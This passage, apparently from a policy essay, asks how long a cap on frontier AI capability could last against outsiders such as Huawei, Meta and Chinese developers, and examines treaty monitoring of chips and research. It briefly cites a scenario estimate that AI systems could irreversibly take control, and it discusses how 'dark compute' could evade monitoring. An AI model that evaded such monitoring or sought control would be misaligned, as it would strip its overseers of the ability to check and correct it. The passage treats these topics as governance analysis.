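| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

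Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

Chan sees the factories that make the processors as the bottleneck instead. Chinese foundries can't buy EUV machines, so they print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which ruins more chips. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that SMIC, China's largest foundry, needs about eight months to turn a blank silicon wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. That suggests memory is the tighter limit for now, even if many of the processors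 are defective.

The Russian outlet CNews, relaying Reuters, reports that Chinese makers raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in two months as high-bandwidth memory grew scarcer. Huawei now charges more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for an Ascend 950DT. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 provides about six times as much. A state can pay the difference, but its spending then buys less compute than the size of the budget suggests.

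Even 4 percent of Nvidia's output may be enough to reach a fixed cap. By their specifications, the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory equal about 120,000 H100s, slightly more than a developer would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. If they worked as efficiently as H100s, they could complete the same run in a little over four months.

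Huawei's Ascend chips probably wouldn't work that well for training. DeepSeek wants them for running finished models, which is less demanding than training. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips. If Huawei solved the reliability problems but its chips achieved only half the efficiency of H100s, the run in Inner Mongolia would take about eight and a half months, which a patient government could easily accept. For a cap near today's frontier, the software and the links between chips may therefore be a bigger obstacle for China than the number of chips.

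A coalition that relied on China's shortage of chips would be fairly safe if the cap lasted a year or two, but much less safe after four. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is between half and four fifths of Nvidia's total production in 2026, though Nvidia would still be far ahead in 2030.

### How China entered the memory-chip industry

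China has already used public money to enter one costly and concentrated industry. By 2016 three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, dominated DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. That year the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei started the company that became ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that the city's investment funds paid 14.4 billion yuan, roughly $2.2 billion at 2026 exchange rates, of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase.

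CXMT needed existing technology as well as money. It built on the designs of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It licensed patents, obtained a large archive of technical documents and hired a senior Qimonda engineer who knew which designs had worked. It also recruited in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. CXMT saved years by starting from other companies' work, as AI developers do when they copy from the leaders.

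CXMT still lost money for most of a decade. It made its first annual profit in 2025, when its accumulated deficit was about 36.65 billion yuan, or $5.5 billion. Few private funds would have waited that long, but Hefei's funds never sold their shares. The full cost of entry was higher because the factories cost more than that, but the deficit equals only about six weeks of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. A large state could afford many losses of that size.

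By 2025 CXMT had 7.7 percent of the world DRAM market, according to its prospectus, cited in *After a blockbuster IPO, can China's memory chipmaker CXMT compete globally* (The Business Times). For the second quarter of 2026, *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Global Times, 2026) gives a share of 7 percent, and *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (China Daily, 2026) gives 10 percent. For the third quarter, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives 9 percent of revenue, up from 5 percent a year earlier. So CXMT took nine or ten years to win somewhat less than a tenth of the market.

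Even then, CXMT became profitable largely because memory was scarce. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30 percent more than its competitors to make each unit of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. In the first quarter of 2026, its shipments grew by 11 percent while its average price rose by about 57 percent. The Korea Herald's *Where CXMT’s IPO money is going* explains that the big three had moved production towards high-bandwidth memory for AI, which left a shortage of ordinary DRAM. A lawsuit filed in the United States in June accuses them of conspiring to restrict supply, which nobody has proved. Whether or not they conspired, the shortage raised prices as a cartel would, which let a high-cost outsider earn large profits.

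Those profits now pay for much of CXMT's growth. The company had revenue of 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares to the public. On the first day of trading, investors valued the company at 3.65 trillion yuan, so the state funds' stake of over 30 percent was worth more than a trillion yuan on paper. Hefei didn't need a quick return, and its investment has so far gained a lot of value.

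CXMT still lags in the most advanced products. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of its HBM3 output is usable. HBM3 is a type of high-bandwidth memory that has been mass-produced elsewhere since 2022, and the leaders have moved on to HBM4. CXMT's prospectus set aside no money specifically for high-bandwidth memory, probably because ordinary DRAM is easier to make and currently more profitable. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to change these priorities, and they expect CXMT to increase its wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

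Judged as an entrant to a commodity market, CXMT would clearly have overcome the barrier, since every chip it sells adds to world supply. But a cap on AI depends more on whether an entrant can match the best product, and after ten years CXMT still can't. That is encouraging for a coalition, but CXMT's competitors kept improving during that time. If they had stopped at HBM3 in 2022, CXMT would now be close to matching them, four or five years later.

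An AI entrant with enough chips should be faster than that. A developer can copy weights and software exactly, while a memory manufacturer has to learn by trial and error how to reduce defects. xAI reached the frontier in about two years, though it could buy Nvidia's best hardware. A Chinese developer confined to domestic chips is still limited by the slower pace of manufacturing, because it depends on companies like Huawei, and Huawei depends on CXMT for memory.

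### Bringing governments into the agreement

State entrants may be easier to deal with than private ones. Few governments could finance a frontier model, and those that could usually announce their programmes and can sign agreements that bind every developer in the country. In 1934 Britain could negotiate over rubber with the Dutch government, but not with 43,000 individual growers in Jambi. Most state-funded entrants also need American chips, so the United States could make restraint a condition of the export licence. A coalition with American support would therefore have considerable power over the United Arab Emirates, South Korea or a European partnership, but little over China if it makes its own chips.

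Governments that want AI for their security, though, have less reason to accept a limit. The potash cartels could satisfy a newcomer with a profitable quota, but a quota would not satisfy a state that fears foreign control. Abecassis and colleagues write that countries without frontier models risk having to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind economically and militarily. A cap that took effect before such countries had built anything would make that choice harder to escape. They might agree to stop at the cap but insist on reaching it first, and once there they would have most of the equipment and skills needed to go past it.

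The strength of China's security motive is less clear than American politicians often assume. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and public services, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at nearly every mental task. A capped model could largely meet those needs. But Chinese military and security agencies also want better AI, and Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to scarce chips. If scarcity explains it, Beijing's aims could grow with its chip supply. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, which suggests that Beijing is not content to stay behind.

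In September 2026, Chinese officials and state media responded with suspicion to the calls to slow down. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called for open and inclusive development of AI and warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He neither accepted nor rejected a limit on capability. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw Amodei's proposal and the US government's refusal to slow down as two ways of containing China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

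Global Times, the state-run newspaper that published Qi's article, also accused the American companies of using safety to protect their markets. It pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and signing enormous compute contracts while its chief executive called for restraint. A Beijing analyst it interviewed said the leaders wanted to turn short-term technical leads into "lasting institutional barriers". A state newspaper chooses its experts, so these articles show the position Beijing is willing to have published, which may not match what its officials think in private.

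The accusation has some basis. Amodei wants China to accept limits on its progress while it remains cut off from advanced chips. A Chinese official could see that as an offer to stop while behind. American critics have said something similar, and Global Times quoted David Sacks calling the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that protect them.

This suspicion makes it hard for an American-led coalition to decide whether to relax export controls on China. The controls slow China down, but Chan argues that they also pushed it to build its own chip industry, and they make American talk of mutual restraint harder to believe. Relaxing them might help persuade China to sign an agreement, but China would keep any chips it bought under the deal if it later withdrew.

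## How long restraint could hold against outsiders

How long an agreement lasts depends mostly on the outsider closest to catching up, and which outsider that is depends on who has joined. A pact among a few American companies would leave out other American companies with their own data centres. An American law would bind those companies too, but not Chinese developers. If China also joined, the remaining outsiders would have few chips, and the main danger would come from hidden projects.

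### A pact among some American companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. If those three agreed on a cap, Meta would be an obvious holdout.

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown that month. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he thinks each developer has the responsibility and the incentive to set a pace at which it can train models safely. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety reasons, and he wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) reports that he also supports independent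 evaluators, and that he thinks legal liability and customers' dislike of unreliable agents push companies towards safety anyway.

None of this is a commitment to race. Zuckerberg says Meta has committed most of its compute to serving people instead of building AI that improves itself. But the remaining compute would be more than enough to exceed a cap. Five percent of the 2.25 million H100-equivalents that Meta owned at the end of 2025 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three months, and 25 percent could complete a run five times as large in the same time.

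So neither money nor chips would stop Meta, but its methods might, since it was still trying to catch up in 2026 despite heavy spending. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* places Meta between Anthropic's leading model, which scores 65 on an index that combines many tests, and the best Chinese model, which scores 47. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long Meta would need to reach a frontier that had stopped advancing. Meta should need less than the six months to a year that researchers give for Chinese developers. If Google didn't join the restraint either, there might be no delay at all.

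Members may also leave before an outsider catches up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, has made this possibility explicit since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

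A pledge of this kind can't produce a joint pause by itself, because it binds only a company that is well ahead of all the others, and at most one company can be. If three leaders made the pledge while their models were about equally good, none of them would have to stop. Even a company with a comfortable lead would be released from the pledge as a holdout came closer. A promise to pause if the others pause would work better among equals, because they could all meet its condition at once, but they would still need a way to deal with Meta.

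### A law for all American developers

A law could bind Meta without its agreement, but the proposals furthest along in Washington mostly concern releases. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that relays Reuters reporting, describes a bill the parties are negotiating that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Such a law wouldn't stop a company from training a more capable model and using it internally.

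The AI Futures Project proposed stronger measures in August 2026. The simplest would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would stop frontier training at once. A longer-lasting version would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers, 25 percent for safety research with published results, and 5 percent for making models more capable. Another option would bar companies from using a model in their own research until at least nine months after it finished training. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check compliance.

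Chinese developers would then be the nearest outsiders. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt, because much of its progress comes from American models and methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI expect only about six months, but they seem to treat the American lead as the catch-up time. Both estimates are judgments that only a real halt could test.

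Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the U.S. lead over China at two to three months, down from 12–14, and notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening chip controls. It also cites usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, where four of the six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026. But low prices drive much of that use, so it is weak evidence about capability. Most comparisons based on tests put the lead at four to seven months.

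An American halt would probably end before China drew level. The AI Futures Project relies on this, since the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. If a six-month lead shrank evenly to nothing over a year, and Washington resumed development when three months of it remained, the halt would last six months. A government that believed every month of lead mattered might end the halt within weeks.

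The AI Futures Project thinks even a short period of restraint could be valuable if developers used it well. In its illustrative example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. Careful regulation that kept the United States ahead of China would reduce this to about 40 percent. The group also argues that racing might not preserve the American lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. Slowing down and greatly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when capabilities become most dangerous.

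### How tightly chips bind China

These estimates predate the November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad, which could lengthen China's catch-up time. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If Washington could cut off both completely, Chinese developers would keep about 55 percent of their compute. By the catch-up formula, that loss would add about four months if their effective compute grew sixfold a year, or six and a half months if it grew threefold.

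The rule may already be having an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a report that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was late with its GLM-5.5 model and might not release it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between the company's major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

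Chinese start-ups are the most exposed to the rule. Chan told Congress that they were short of both chips and capital. According to Mint, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar companies make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A shortage of chips can therefore make it harder for them to raise capital. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and probably large stocks of Nvidia chips, so the rule may remove several Chinese outsiders while doing much less to slow the strongest one.

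Workarounds also remain. Middlemen might rent computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large number of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because China has effectively blocked their import to help its own chipmakers. Beijing could let them in at any time. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Developers who halted in 2027 would therefore face a less predictable competitor than if they had halted in 2026.

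### Less compute or later releases

In December 2026 ChinaTalk compared two kinds of American slowdown. Its baseline puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American developers so closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

The first kind of slowdown restricts what companies put into development, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one, so a developer can give up a large share of its compute and lose a much smaller share of its lead.

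If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, as in the Institute for Progress figures, an eightfold advantage is worth nearly ten. American developers that gave up half of their compute would therefore lose a little over three months of their lead. If they gave up nine tenths, they would lose about 11 months.

The limits that the AI Futures Project proposes are closer to the second case. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so a rule that left 5 percent would mean a tenfold cut. The group assumes that the published safety research would accidentally advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The effective cut would then be fivefold, and developers would lose seven or eight months. Outsiders could read the published research too. The loss would build up gradually, and Chinese developers would also have less to copy. Still,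 ChinaTalk's conclusion is much more likely to hold for moderate limits than for limits that nearly stop progress.

ChinaTalk also assumes that Chinese developers won't find better methods faster than American developers, who have more compute and can therefore run more experiments. That assumption is reasonable today, but it would be less reasonable under a strict American limit, which would take away the compute for those experiments.

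The other kind of slowdown lets companies keep building but makes them hold back finished models for longer while they test them. Suppose American developers now wait two months before release and Chinese models are nine months behind the best unreleased American ones. An extra six-month delay then has very different effects depending on how much Chinese developers rely on American releases:

| After the extra delay | Chinese progress depends fully on American releases | Chinese progress doesn't depend on them |
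|---|---|---|
| American lead, counting unreleased models | 15 months | 9 months |
| American lead among released models | 7 months | 1 month |

ChinaTalk expects a result nearer the first column, and concludes that delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. American companies would suffer most in the second column. ChinaTalk doubts that all their lost sales would go to Chinese competitors, but even a small part could matter. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a tenth of the two American companies' revenue moved to those six, the Chinese companies' revenue would roughly double.

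Delays would do little against a thief who stole a model's weights before its release. ChinaTalk suggests that governments could combine delays with limits on compute. The delays might then restore some of the lead lost because of the limits.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

Sacks suspects that the leading companies want these rules for their own benefit. On 13 September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. In the post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he accuses them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to have evaluators police competitors who aren't even at the frontier. If they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, he would regard it as "just another bid for regulatory capture".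 He would rather rely on companies' liability for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has chosen a similar approach, with strict rules that apply from 9 December.

Competition officials are suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies were asking for both an antitrust exemption and "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." The administration has called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that rules could protect incumbents because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily and a start-up can't. Its historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated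 American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

On antitrust, The Indian Express reports that Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks. That may well be true of sharing information about cyberattacks, but it is less clear for an agreement on how capable each company's next model may be, which looks more like a cartel's quota. A cap imposed by law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not be agreeing on the limit among themselves.

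The objection about fixed costs is weak for a cap that applies only to the largest training runs. Only companies that can afford a $500 million run would have to pay for an audit of one, and the audit would add little to their costs. But the objection gets stronger as regulators lower the cap to keep up with better methods, because the cap would eventually apply to companies for which an audit is a serious expense.

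The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute treats all frontier companies alike, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. The system it prefers, in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, depends on judgments whose bias would be hard to prove. Sacks's complaint that METR, an evaluator Amodei named, has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff would be a much stronger objection to that system than to a compute limit.

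Sacks's challenge to slow down without conditions is a fair test of whether a company would sacrifice anything for safety, but a poor test of whether it sincerely wants restraint. If only Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, high entry costs would protect them from start-ups but not from Google or Meta, so a company could want everybody to slow down and still have good reason not to go first. It could also profit from rules that reduce the danger, so proof of a selfish motive wouldn't show whether the rules were worth having.

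### The United States and China together

If the United States and China both accepted a limit, it would bind all the developers closest to the frontier. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for this case, in which the two countries would lead a coalition that tried to bring in nearly every other state. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligent AI safely, which might take decades.

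The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4 and about a quarter of the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. People could keep using existing models, but new training runs would have to use far less compute than those for today's frontier models.

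To enforce this, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 35 percent utilisation, 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in three weeks but would need nearly six years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips as they left the factory. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to check whether chips were training new models or running old ones.

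The most controversial part of Scher and colleagues' proposal is a ban on research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the monitoring. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without the ban, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters as methods improved, until ordinary consumer computers were enough to build dangerous AI.

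Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest regularly revising the compute limits instead, using capability tests to measure how far methods have advanced. Governments would then not have to police ideas, at least while the relevant clusters were still large enough to find.

Some chips would probably escape monitoring, and the AI Futures Project calls these "dark compute". How dangerous they are depends heavily on how fast research improves training methods. Today somebody would need to hide about 100,000 H100s to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days. If methods improved threefold a year, 11,000 would be enough after two years, and 16 would be enough after about eight, which is within the draft's limit on unmonitored chips. Reaching that point would take about five years if progress were sixfold a year, and more than 20 if the research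 ban slowed it to 1.5-fold. These are long extrapolations, and methods that work well on large clusters may not work on 16 chips. But they suggest that controlling chips could be enough for years, and that restraint lasting decades would also require controlling research.

Countries outside the agreement are a more visible threat. Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China to fail without global enforcement once the next closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years. They propose using export controls and sanctions against a state that refuses to join, then other means of disrupting its project. The shortage of chips would hinder a rich state much more than the cost would.

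The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, and potentially decades, compared with at most a year or so for an American law. An American law doesn't control foreign competitors, so the government has to watch them and speed up again when one gets close. An international agreement removes that deadline, which gives governments time to build complicated safeguards and correct their mistakes. The estimate assumes that the agreement is stable, which the group considers much more important here than for a domestic law.

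The sudden collapse of an international agreement could be worse than a failed domestic pause. Unless the agreement also limited chip production, computing power would pile up while nobody could use it to train better models. The AI Futures Project compares this stockpile to dry tinder. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year for five years, developers would have 32 times as much computing power when the agreement ended as when it began. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so more than two years of normal growth would be available at once. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response, which would presumably leave neither side with chips for a race.

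Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic solution, in which countries would dismantle the existing chips and the industry that makes them. Anyone who broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, giving others plenty of time to intervene. The researchers decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI. Their draft therefore accepts that a large country could break out fairly quickly, and relies on inspectors to notice and governments to act.

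### Compared with trees and mines

Outsiders in commodity markets often need longer to add capacity than AI developers do. Large mines, for example, commonly take more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

| Outsider | What it has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Mining company | Find a deposit and open a large mine | Often over 10 years |
| Rubber grower | Plant trees and wait for them to mature | 5 to 6 years |
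| New AI company with ample money | Build a cluster and reach the frontier, as xAI did | 2 years |
| Chinese developers after an American halt | Catch up, mostly with existing chips | 6 to 12 months |
| American holdout at the frontier | Complete one more large training run | 3 months |
| Country without chips, after the world has dismantled its chip industry | Build the infrastructure again | 10 years or more |

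The contrast arises partly from comparing new rubber plantations with AI developers' existing chips, and rubber growers outside the British scheme also had mature trees to tap. But no single grower could undo the scheme, whereas one AI developer with enough chips can exceed a cap. High costs keep the number of AI outsiders small, but the one closest to exceeding a cap could do so years sooner than a new plantation could produce rubber.

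Chip manufacturing is the part of AI that most resembles mining, because new producers take years to get established. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that allows about ten years to catch up with American chip production and accepts weaker models until then. An agreement that controlled chips could benefit from this delay, but it would first have to deal with the millions of chips companies already own.

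Nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison than any commodity, because one successful outsider was enough to end the American monopoly, which Asia Society points out lasted just four years. The Soviet Union had help from spies but still had to build reactors and a plutonium plant before it could test a bomb. A developer that already has a large cluster and can copy much of the knowledge it needs has far less to build.
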